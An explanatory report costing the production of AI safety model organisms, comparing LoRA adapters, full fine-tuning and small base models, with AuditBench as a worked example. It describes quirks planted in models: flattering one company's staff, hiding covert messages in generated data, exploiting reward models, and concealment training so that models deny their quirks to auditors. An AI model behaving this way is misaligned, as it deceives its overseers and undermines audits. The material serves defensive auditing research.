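# What it costs to mass-produce model organisms with adapters and small models

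## Model organisms, suites and what fidelity means

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to show a known behavior. Researchers use it to test or train methods and AI agents that look for hidden behaviors in models. Because they know what they planted, they can tell whether a search found it. The term comes from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists treat model organisms as experimental tools, while philosophers ask how they represent other systems and what justifies choosing them. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) compare AI model organisms to the lab mice used in medicine.

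In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argued for building model organisms. They thought there was almost no strong empirical evidence at the time for the most worrying failures, such as AI systems that trick the people training them. Early organisms were mostly single projects. Researchers now also build suites, which are sets of organisms meant to be used together, and a large suite is affordable only if each organism is cheap.

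### One quirk and the search for it

The behavior planted in a model organism is its quirk. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 56 organisms, includes a quirk called Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a quirk as a trigger plus a reaction. For Contextual Optimism, the trigger is any sign that the user works at Anthropic, and the reaction is praise. Someone who shows the model a flawed research plan without naming an employer gets ordinary criticism, and could chat for hours without noticing the quirk.

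An investigator agent is an AI agent that questions or inspects a model, then reports what behavior it thinks someone planted there. With black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, the agent can converse with the model, write the start of an answer for the model to continue, or have the model generate what a user would say next. White-box tools read or change the model's internals, mainly its activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. One such tool splits activations into features that people can label. Another adds a vector to the activations to push the model's answers toward a trait such as honesty.

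When researchers plant a behavior in a model, they can check the agent's report against it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model toward a known objective so that they had clear criteria for judging an audit's final answer. If an agent reports on an ordinary commercial model, nobody can say what it missed. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd behaviors that their starting model already had, so an agent can find a real problem and still get no credit for it.

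One organism with a known answer is enough for a demonstration, but not for training an agent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, whereas researchers can start any number of agents from the same initial state. This solves the problem for testing, but training is meant to make the agent retain what it learned from earlier audits. An agent rewarded a thousand times on Contextual Optimism could raise its score by always answering "it flatters Anthropic staff". To learn auditing, it needs to train on many quirks, and researchers need to hold back others to test whether what it learned generalizes.

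Testing also benefits from having many organisms. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes measuring progress by how well auditing agents do on a standard suite. In a reply to the post, Fabien Roger guesses that a given technique will often score close to 0% or close to 100% on a given organism, and that its score will differ massively between organisms. If Roger is right, a result on a single organism is weak evidence of how well the technique works in general. Clymer makes a similar argument in *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, using vaccines as an analogy. Someone wondering whether a vaccine will work for them should look at trials on thousands of varied subjects rather than search for one person just like them. Clymer wants hundreds of organisms, and ideally thousands, for testing white-box detectors.

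### Ways of planting a quirk

Every organism starts from a base model, which here means whatever model the researchers begin with, even if its developer has already tuned it for chat (elsewhere the term often means only a model without that tuning). Fine-tuning trains this model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while a LoRA adapter keeps the original weights frozen and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them in each adapted layer.

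The training data can take several forms:

- Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations in which the assistant shows the quirk. For Contextual Optimism, another model plays the biased assistant, and the organism learns to reproduce its side of the conversation.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on generated documents that describe the quirk or assume it, such as an invented report in which evaluators notice the assistant going easy on Anthropic staff. The documents describe the behavior without demonstrating it in conversation.
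- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Researchers can combine these methods. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 such flaws, including a preference for answers that recommend a movie. Then they sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each one by how many of the applicable flaws it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest for DPO. A final round of DPO trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned. Many auditing organisms get some training of this kind,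 because a model that describes its quirk when asked makes a poor auditing exercise.

### The four parts of the bill

The first cost is generating the training data. Another language model usually writes it, so most of the money goes on that model's output and on filtering. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted three demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model, by training it on multiple-choice medical questions. For each bias, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 1,500 examples containing the trigger and 500 without it, and they discarded near-duplicates and examples that failed their checks. This cost depends on how many different quirks a suite has, not on the size of the base model. AuditBench, for example, reused the data from its 70-billion-parameter organisms to train a 14-billion-parameter set.

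The next cost is training, and it increases with the size of the base model and the amount of data. The cost per usable organism also includes discarded attempts. For a single bias, toward aggressive treatment of young patients, Wang and colleagues trained 144 versions and selected those that showed the bias reliably enough. The versions covered four recipes at twelve settings each, with three random seeds per setting.

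Someone then has to check whether the quirk appears when it should and only then, and what else changed. Each check requires sampling many answers from the organism and, usually, paying for a second model to grade them.

The last cost is running the organism while agents study it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran their investigator agent 16 times on each organism with each of 13 tool setups, for a total of 208 investigations per organism. Both the organism and the agent generate output in every investigation. White-box tools require access to the organism's activations, so researchers usually have to host it themselves. Training an agent may take far more investigations than testing one, so this cost can exceed the others.

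A rough formula holds the parts together. Let *Q* be the number of distinct quirk datasets and *g* the cost of generating one. Let *N* be the number of organisms, *t* the cost of training one (failed attempts included), *c* the cost of checking it, *k* the number of investigations it undergoes and *a* the cost of each. The total is then

*Q* · *g* + *N* · (*t* + *c* + *k* · *a*).

Adapters mainly lower *t*. A smaller base model lowers *t*, *c* and the part of *a* spent on the organism, but not the part spent on the agent. Neither lowers *g*.

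Every term includes people's time, which was probably the largest item for early organisms. Replying to comments on the 2025 post, Marks estimated that the organism in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* took 8 to 12 person-months, with about 30% of that spent getting synthetic document fine-tuning to work. Marks guessed that a second organism of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 person-months. Even at the low end, making a hundred that way would take 150 person-months, or more than twelve years of one person's work. Mass production therefore depends on an automated pipeline as much as on cheap computing.

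### Four senses of fidelity

Fidelity is how far the results and skills gained by working with an organism carry over to the models it stands for. It covers four separate properties, and a cheap recipe can preserve some while losing others.

At its most basic, fidelity means that the quirk is present. Wang and colleagues measure this with two rates: the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the behavior, *r*, and the same share after they remove the trigger, *r*c. A good organism has a high *r* and a low *r*c. If a supposed Contextual Optimism model praised everybody, *r* would be high, but the answer key would be wrong. An agent that correctly reported "it flatters all users" might lose credit, and training would then discourage accurate reports.

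A high rate of misbehavior can also hide instability. Graham and colleagues object that researchers often credit organisms with goals or personas based on how frequently they misbehave, though such a claim presupposes that the model holds the goal or persona stably. They sample 20 answers to the same question and have a judge model sort them into mutually incompatible positions. The score is the entropy −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the fraction of answers in each position. It is zero when all 20 answers are compatible.

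Fidelity also requires keeping the model's other abilities intact. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* likens losing them to SpongeBob becoming an excellent waiter but forgetting everything else, including his own name. Wang and colleagues check for this damage by comparing the organism's scores with its base model's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades chat answers. An agent trained on damaged organisms may learn the shortcut of spotting models that ramble, which wouldn't help it detect a fluent model with a hidden bias. What counts as damage is debatable, however. One commenter on the Arcadia post argued that lower scores are expected for organisms that were never meant to be normal assistants, such as one trained to be poetic.

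A third requirement is that the organism's weights and activations carry no artificial mark of the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject may shift a model's activations even on unrelated text, in a direction that reveals the subject. Following their method, Wang and colleagues run the organism and its base model on the openings of 10,000 web passages, average the difference in activations at the middle layer, translate that difference into candidate words, and count how many relate to the quirk. If the words include "Anthropic" and "praise" when the text has nothing to do with AI companies, a white-box tool can succeed by detecting traces of the fine-tuning that wouldn't exist in a model whose bias arose by accident. Such traces matter much less for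 an agent restricted to conversation, because it never sees activations, though marks in the organism's prose would still matter.

Finally, a skill that an agent learns on the organism should transfer to other models. These may have a new quirk planted by the same recipe, a quirk planted by a recipe the agent has never met, a different base model, or no planted quirk at all, and success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Transfer is the property a buyer of organisms wants. The other three are useful largely because researchers can measure them on the organism itself, before spending anything on an agent. Transfer to a model with no planted quirk is the hardest to verify, because researchers have no known answer to check the agent's findings against. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own agents' results that planted behaviors may not be representative of those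 in real models.

How much realism an organism needs depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes worst-case organisms, which are built to make a safety method's task as hard as possible; natural organisms, which show how a failure could arise in plausible training; and constructed organisms, which are given a feared property directly so that researchers can study it. Ward classes AuditBench as a worst-case suite. A worst-case organism's artificial origin matters little if the organism is harder to audit than a real case of the failure. Researchers would need to show that it is harder, however, and readable traces in the activations would make it easier to audit.

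Researchers with a fixed budget must choose how many organisms to make, of what size, and by what method. Clymer argues that variety can make up for some lack of realism, which favors many cheap organisms. But Clymer also judged the project's own organisms, mostly 70-billion-parameter models, too weak at reasoning for the results to transfer to powerful AI, and recommended more capable base models next time. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Marks's post, worries that test cases will differ too much from the forms of misalignment that matter most, partly because current models are unreliable at concealing secret aims. If Greenblatt is right, training an agent on a thousand small organisms could teach it the wrong skill.

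## How full fine-tuning, adapters and small models differ in cost

Researchers who already have the training data for a quirk can save money on the organism by training fewer parameters with an adapter or by starting from a smaller base model. An adapter reduces training compute by only about a third, but it needs far less memory and storage, and it lets hundreds of organisms share one copy of the base model. A smaller base model reduces compute, memory and storage roughly in proportion to its size.

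### Why an adapter saves only a third of the arithmetic

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. For each such matrix *W*, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) adds this correction:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

If *W* is an *m* × *n* matrix, then *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*, where *r* is the rank. The constant α scales the correction. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-64 adapter trains 64 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 524,000, which is 3% as many.

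Training does not become thirty times cheaper, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, breaks the work on one matrix into three steps:

1. The forward pass multiplies the layer's input by *W*. This takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two operations.
2. The backward pass computes how a change in the layer's input would change the loss, which is the measure of the model's error. This takes another two operations per weight.
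3. The backward pass also computes how a change in each weight would change the loss, for two more.

Full fine-tuning needs all three steps, so a model with *P* parameters takes about 6*P* operations per token. Adapter training still has to pass the error signal back through the frozen weights to reach adapters in earlier layers, but it doesn't compute gradients for those weights. It therefore takes about 4*P* operations per token, plus a few more for *A* and *B*. For a square matrix of width *d*, training an adapter of rank *r* takes 2/3 + 2*r*/*d* as many operations as full fine-tuning. At a width of 4,096, that is 70% for rank 64 and 79% for rank 256.

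The count leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which take the same compute under both methods and make up a larger share of the total for long texts. Many training setups recompute activations during the backward pass to save memory. That adds about 2*P* to both methods, so the adapter saves only a quarter of the compute.

For a typical small quirk dataset, the computation costs little with either full fine-tuning or an adapter. Training three times on 2,000 conversations of 500 tokens each processes 3 million tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on that many tokens takes 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations. If an Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for this work, sustains 400 trillion operations per second (about 40% of its rated peak), full fine-tuning takes 53 minutes of GPU time and an adapter takes 35. At $4 per GPU-hour, the difference is a little over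 a dollar.

### Memory and storage

The larger saving is in memory. In a common setup, with the Adam optimizer and mixed-precision arithmetic, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. The table applies these counts to three sizes of base model. The adapter figures assume a rank-64 adapter on every linear layer of the Llama model of that size.

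| Base model | Memory for full fine-tuning | Memory for adapter training | Full copy on disk | Adapter on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 GB | 2.7 GB | 2 GB | 0.09 GB |
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 19 GB | 16 GB | 0.34 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 153 GB | 140 GB | 1.7 GB |

In each of Llama 70B's 80 layers, the input and output widths of the seven linear matrices add up to 161,792. Multiplying that sum by 80 layers and by rank 64 gives an adapter of about 0.83 billion parameters, or 1.7 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

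An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 14 of them, which in practice means two eight-GPU machines. Adapter training could barely fit on two GPUs, and four would leave more room. Thinking Machines Lab says that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model, whereas adapter training takes only slightly more than running it. With a 1-billion-parameter model, both methods fit on one GPU, so the adapter's memory saving may not change the cost.

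These figures leave out activations, which can take up a lot of memory. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports 28.5 GB of memory use when training a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter Llama, about twice what the byte count predicts. A rank-4 adapter used 28.15 GB, so choosing a very low rank saves hardly any training memory once the base model is frozen.

Adapters save disk space. A hundred fully fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter organisms take up 14 TB, while a hundred rank-64 adapters and one copy of the base model take up about 306 GB. At rank 1, each adapter takes up only 26 MB.

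Researchers who have already paid for full fine-tuning can still get some of the savings of an adapter. Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues extract an adapter from a finished model by subtracting the base model's weights from its weights and computing a low-rank approximation of the difference, which requires no training data or gradients. The approximation can lose part of what the model learned, so researchers who compress an organism this way should check that it still has its quirk.

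### Running hundreds of organisms on one base model

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the method, points out that serving *N* separately fine-tuned models requires keeping *N* full models in memory. If 200 investigator agents each question a different 70-billion-parameter organism at the same time, the full copies take up 28 terabytes of GPU memory, which would fill 350 H100s. Most of those GPUs would sit nearly idle, because a single conversation uses very little of a GPU's computing capacity.

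Adapters avoid this because the server can split the calculation. For an input *x*, the adapted layer's output is *Wx* + (α/*r*) *BAx*. Most of the computation is in *Wx*, which uses the same matrix for every organism, so the server computes it for all the requests in one batch. It then computes the small correction, (α/*r*) *BAx*, for each request with that request's adapter and adds it to *Wx*. Apart from rounding, each agent gets the same answers as it would from a separate model.

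In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built a server around this split. It stores all the adapters in the machine's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs, fetching adapters for the next batch while the current one runs. On a single A100 (the GPU generation before the H100) with Llama-7B and rank-8 adapters, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When they merged each adapter into its own copy of the model, throughput was 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters, and the GPU ran out of memory at 100. A third setup, which kept one model and swapped adapters between batches, handled 0.88 requests per second with 5 adapters and 0.25 with 100.

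The nearly flat throughput up to 2,000 adapters depends partly on how requests are spread across them. Sheng and colleagues simulated requests that heavily favored some adapters, and they say throughput levels off because the number of active adapters in each batch stops growing. Agents that study every organism equally often would be harder to serve.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured something closer to that case in vLLM, a widely used serving program. They kept the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of distinct adapters from 8 to 128. On Llama-3.2-3B, the time to generate one more token for every request rose from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds, so total output fell by more than half, from about 11,700 to 5,200 tokens per second. However, 128 separate copies of the model would take roughly 800 GB of memory for their weights alone.

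Part of the slowdown comes from wasted work. The server reserves GPU capacity for each adapter as if that adapter had to process the whole batch. When Li and colleagues sized the reservation to the largest number of requests for any one adapter, the adapter computation took 28.1% less time at 128 adapters. Their full system is up to three times as fast as vLLM, partly because it switches the adapter off partway through an answer and lets the base model finish. That may be fine for a math assistant, but an organism's quirk is in its adapter, so the agent would be questioning a mixture of the organism and its base model. Suite builders would do better to use the improved scheduling without the early switch-off. For suites spread over several machines, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a server that assigns adapters to machines by rank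 and demand, and reports up to twice S-LoRA's throughput at the same response-time target.

Rank matters more here than it did in training. If all 200 organisms in the example are active at once, their rank-64 adapters take up about 330 GB of GPU memory, more than twice as much as the base model. The adapters and base model together need most of an eight-GPU machine. At rank 8, the adapters take up about 41 GB.

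Full copies are still workable for a one-off test, because researchers can load one organism, run all its investigations in parallel, and then load the next. They work less well for training an agent, because each round of training should ideally cover many quirks, and loading 140 GB for each one would waste a lot of time. Sharing a base model therefore lowers the organism's part of the cost per investigation (*a* in the formula for the total bill) only if agents study many organisms at once. Researchers using white-box tools can also switch an adapter off to compare the organism with its base model, without loading another copy.

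### What a smaller base model saves

Every quantity so far grows with the number of parameters. Going from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion divides the arithmetic, the memory, the size of a full copy and the cost of generating text by almost nine. By contrast, a single 70-billion-parameter organism costs about as much to run with an adapter as without one.

Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes much less computation than training an adapter on a 70-billion-parameter model, at about 48 billion operations per token compared with about 280 billion. It also needs slightly less memory, at 128 GB compared with 153 GB. However, it takes more storage, because the small model's full copy is 16 GB and the large model's adapter is only 1.7 GB.

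A builder can combine the two methods by training an adapter on a small model, and an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model trains on a single GPU. An adapter on a large model keeps most of that model's abilities if the training goes well, whereas a small base model lacks those abilities from the start. Adjusting the adapter's rank or learning rate won't add the reasoning that a more complicated quirk may need.

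### When an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning

The adapter's savings matter only if it learns the quirk well. Thinking Machines Lab tested how well adapters learn, using ranks from 1 to 512 on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For supervised training, they used one dataset of instruction-following examples and one of reasoning examples, and compared the loss at each training step. In every condition, they also searched for the best learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, because a rate that suits one method can make the other look worse than it is.

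With enough rank, the adapters' learning curves were nearly the same as those of full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and fell behind once they ran out of capacity. The match depended on four conditions:

- The adapter has to cover all the layers, and especially the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with a similar number of trained parameters (0.25 billion at rank 256, against 0.24 billion for MLP layers at rank 128).
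- The learning rate should be about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave 9.8. For very short runs, of up to roughly 100 steps, preliminary evidence favored about 15 times.
- The dataset must not exceed the adapter's capacity. Beyond that point the adapter still improves, but less efficiently.
- The batch size, meaning the number of examples per update, should be small. On a 10,000-example set, adapters lost more than full fine-tuning did as batches grew, and raising the rank did not help. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on these experiments, advises staying below 32.

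We can roughly estimate how much capacity a quirk needs. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorizing a typical text dataset takes around 1 bit per token. The 2,000 conversations from the earlier example contain 1 million tokens, so memorizing them would take about 1 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters and could in principle hold 6 million bits. That figure is a ceiling for very long training, though, and doesn't help much in predicting how quickly the adapter would reach it.

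Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, tested adapters on writing clinical notes. Those of rank 1 and rank 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up. That is 15 times as many examples as Wang and colleagues used for each of their demographic biases, and the examples were long, at about 6,000 tokens each. A low-rank adapter should therefore be enough for a small set of conversations, but may not be for a large collection of synthetic documents. Hugging Face suggests rank 256 for supervised training at ordinary scale.

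Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. The model generates answers and is trained on their scores, so it learns roughly one bit per answer. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers to each, or around 320,000 bits, and rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Hugging Face got the same result in a smaller test, with a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 500 steps.

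LoRA does not always match full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods by training an encoder, a model that classifies text instead of writing it, to recognize unsafe prompts. Over 15 random seeds per method, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. The learning rates followed the tenfold rule, but both were four times too high, which lowered validation accuracy by 0.2 points for full fine-tuning and 3.4 for LoRA. Much of the gap may therefore come from the learning rate. Still, adapters seem more sensitive to a poor setting, which is a risk for someone making hundreds of organisms with one fixed recipe.

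### Equal scores, different weights

Two models can have the same loss even though their weights are structured differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) showed this by comparing weight matrices before and after training using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies its input along each one. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions were still close to those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, resembled none of the original ones.

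The study examined RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on six classification tasks, and Llama models trained on math, code and instructions. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, intruder dimensions appeared at adapter ranks up to 256 but were absent at rank 2,048. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them.

Intruder dimensions also seem to cause forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix of a Llama 2 model trained on math, the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by 33.3%, while accuracy on the math task dropped by only 0.1%. Overall, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it gained more intruder dimensions and could forget more. A builder who raises the learning rate to instill a quirk that is hard to train may therefore damage the organism's other abilities.

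Training in several stages could make this worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning. Auditing organisms are often trained in similar stages, one to plant the quirk and another to train the model not to reveal it. Continuing to train the same adapter, instead of merging it and starting a new one, might avoid some of the damage, but the experiment did not test this.

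Whether an adapter creates intruder dimensions also depends heavily on the base model. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a formula for how strong an adapter's update must be before an intruder dimension appears in a layer. Its predictions were within a factor of two on 82% of layers. At rank 256, intruder dimensions appeared in none of the layers in OLMo-2, 8–17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral. Doubling the strength of the Mistral adapter after training ruined the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 9.7 to 9,092. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes so widely that it stays far below the threshold in every layer.

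This affects a suite's fidelity, specifically whether its models carry artificial marks of training. A tool that reads weights could learn to detect intruder dimensions from adapter training instead of quirks, and would then fail on a model whose developer used full fine-tuning. None of these weight studies trained an auditing agent, so we don't know how often this would happen. Raising the adapter's rank may not help much. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping found in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that trained adapters often concentrate their changes in far fewer directions than their nominal rank allows.

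Several newer methods try to make adapters behave more like full fine-tuning. LoFT, by Tastan and colleagues, corrects the optimizer's running averages so that each update is as close as possible to the one full fine-tuning would make. At rank 16, with the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, LoFT averaged 76.08% on commonsense questions and LoRA averaged 73.57%, but LoFT used 25.65% more memory. With Llama 2 the gap was wider, at 80.46% to 68.69%.

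But they took LoRA's learning rate and other settings from an earlier paper instead of tuning them. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that this is common, with 46 of 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants reporting results at a fixed learning rate. They tuned the rate separately for LoRA and nine variants, including LoFT, on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ten methods' best accuracies on math problems were within 0.84 percentage points of one another. Tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters gave similar results but didn't include LoFT. A suite builder would probably gain more from a learning-rate search than from a newer adapter. However, those tests measured accuracy, and a variant might still cause less forgetting.

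### Quantized base models and steering vectors

A quantized adapter (QLoRA is the best-known version) is cheaper to train than an ordinary adapter because the base model's frozen weights take about 4 bits each instead of 16. A 70-billion-parameter base model then needs about 35 GB instead of 140 GB. Training a rank-64 adapter brings the total to around 48 GB before activations, which can fit on one H100. The amount of computation doesn't fall, because the GPU has to expand the weights again before it multiplies by them. The rounding also changes the base model slightly, so researchers should check the quirk in the format that the agents will use.

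A steering vector is smaller still. It is a list of numbers that the researcher adds to the model's activations at a chosen layer. For Llama 70B it holds 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, compared with 13 million numbers for a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer. The researcher can train it with the base model frozen and stop the backward pass at the layer where the vector is added. But the same vector is added whatever the user writes, so it probably suits a constant trait, such as flattery toward everyone, better than a quirk that needs a specific trigger.

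### Prices in late 2026

The price of renting an H100 depends heavily on the provider. Spheron, which rents out GPUs itself, charged $2.64 per GPU-hour in late October 2026. Its comparison from the same month lists Runpod at about $2.89 to $3.99, depending on the version of the card, and Amazon's on-demand rate at about $6.88. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $5.97 for reserved, prepaid capacity at Amazon. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) lists an eight-GPU machine on Google Cloud at $88.49 per hour, or about $11 per GPU. The comparisons sometimes disagree, as with Microsoft's Azure, which IntuitionLabs lists at $6.98 and Spheron, using a July price, at $12.29. The research firm SemiAnalysis had its H100 price index at $2.82 in March, close to the lowest prices listed here.

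Researchers can also pay per token and leave the hardware to someone else. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists the rates for its adapter-training service. In mid-November 2026 they included the following, in dollars per million tokens:

| Base model | Parameters used per token | Training | Reading input | Writing output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.44 | 0.195 | 0.60 |
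| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 1.463 | 0.30 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 4.103 | 0.6975 | 5.595 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 0.737 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 104 billion | 32.00 | 6.00 | 25.00 |

Training price depends on more than model size. Qwen3.5-9B costs more than three times as much to train as Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small part of its 117 billion parameters for each token, costs half as much to train as Qwen3.5-9B. A builder who wants a larger organism on a small budget could start with it. The service withdrew its Llama models in June 2026, and its largest remaining model that uses all its weights for every token is the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. At that model's price per parameter, training an adapter on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $11 per million tokens.

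The service charges well above the cost of the computation. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on one million tokens takes about 4.5 minutes of H100 time under the earlier assumptions, which costs roughly 30 cents at Runpod's higher rate. The rest of the $4.10 presumably covers overhead, idle machines and profit. In return, the customer doesn't have to rent a whole machine for a job that lasts a few minutes.

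At these rates, the 3 million training tokens in the earlier example cost $1.32 on Qwen3-8B and $12.31 on Qwen3.8-27B. Running the organism soon costs more than training it. If it reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 in each investigation, the 208 investigations that each AuditBench organism went through would cost about $11 on the smaller model and $52 on the larger one. These estimates don't include discounts for repeated input or the cost of running the investigator agent.

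## AuditBench, 56 organisms on a 70-billion-parameter model

Sheshadri and colleagues made all 56 AuditBench organisms by training adapters on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with four versions for each of 14 quirks. The versions differ in whether the researchers used transcripts or documents to plant the quirk, and in how they trained the model not to reveal it. Under the assumptions below, training the whole suite costs about $560 in GPU time, or 3% of the cost of building the suite and auditing it once.

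### The recipe

Some quirks are much easier to notice than others. An organism with the Flattery quirk always flatters the user, so the quirk shows in almost any conversation. Increasing Pep makes the model peppier as a conversation goes on, so it is hard to notice in the first answer. With Data Poisoning, the model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. All the organisms play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company. During audits, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) assigns this role without mentioning the quirk.

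To plant a quirk, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, with eight examples per update. For each quirk they made one adapter from transcripts and another from documents:

- The transcript set has 6,000 two-turn conversations. In half of them, a version of Claude Sonnet without the usual refusals plays PRISM-4 with the quirk, in scenarios that include borderline cases where the quirk should not appear. The other half are ordinary conversations, which teach the organism to behave normally most of the time. Training counts only the assistant's messages.
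- The document set has 40,000 documents. Claude Opus 4.1 invents a story in which researchers discover the quirk in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the documents from these.

At this stage, many organisms reveal their planted behavior. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues put the verbalization rate (the share of a model's answers that correctly describe its own planted behavior) at about 51% for document organisms and 9% for transcript organisms. The gap makes sense because the documents describe the quirk, while the transcripts only show examples of it.

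A second stage therefore trains the organism not to admit to its quirk. One model tries to elicit admissions from a Claude model that has the quirk in its instructions, and another rewrites any admissions to remove the revealing part. In the supervised version of this stage, the organism trains on the rewritten answers. The other version uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than the pairs DPO needs, so the original admissions can serve as bad examples. Both versions include 1,000 transcripts that show the quirk, so that the organism doesn't lose it. After KTO, the verbalization rate was about 2% for document organisms and 1% for transcript organisms.

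The second stage trains a new adapter while the first stays frozen, and the finished organism uses the sum of the two. Leaving out the scaling constants, each adapted matrix becomes

*W*′ = *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

where the first product carries the quirk and the second carries the concealment. The combined correction can have a rank of up to 128. Because the first adapter doesn't change, it can serve two organisms, one for each kind of concealment training. The suite then needs 28 adapters for planting quirks and 56 for concealing them.

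An adapter trained on documents to instill the Increasing Pep behavior is a 3.31 GB file on Hugging Face, which matches 4 bytes per parameter rather than 2. At that size, all 84 adapters would take up 278 GB.

### An itemized bill

Sheshadri and colleagues don't publish a budget, but they describe the work in enough detail to estimate one. The prices here are assumptions: $4 per H100-hour; $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for a mid-priced commercial model such as Claude Sonnet; and $1 and $5 for a cheaper one such as Claude Haiku.

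At 1,500 tokens per transcript, a transcript set contains 9 million tokens. At four operations per parameter per token, training an adapter on the set takes 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1.75 hours of H100 time at 40% utilization, which costs $7. If each transcript takes 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens to generate, including the plan for the conversation, generating the set costs $270, nearly 40 times as much as training on it.

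The gap between writing and training costs is smaller for documents, because there are more of them and a cheaper model writes them. If they average 750 tokens, training on 40,000 documents takes 5.8 hours and costs $23, while writing them costs about $210.

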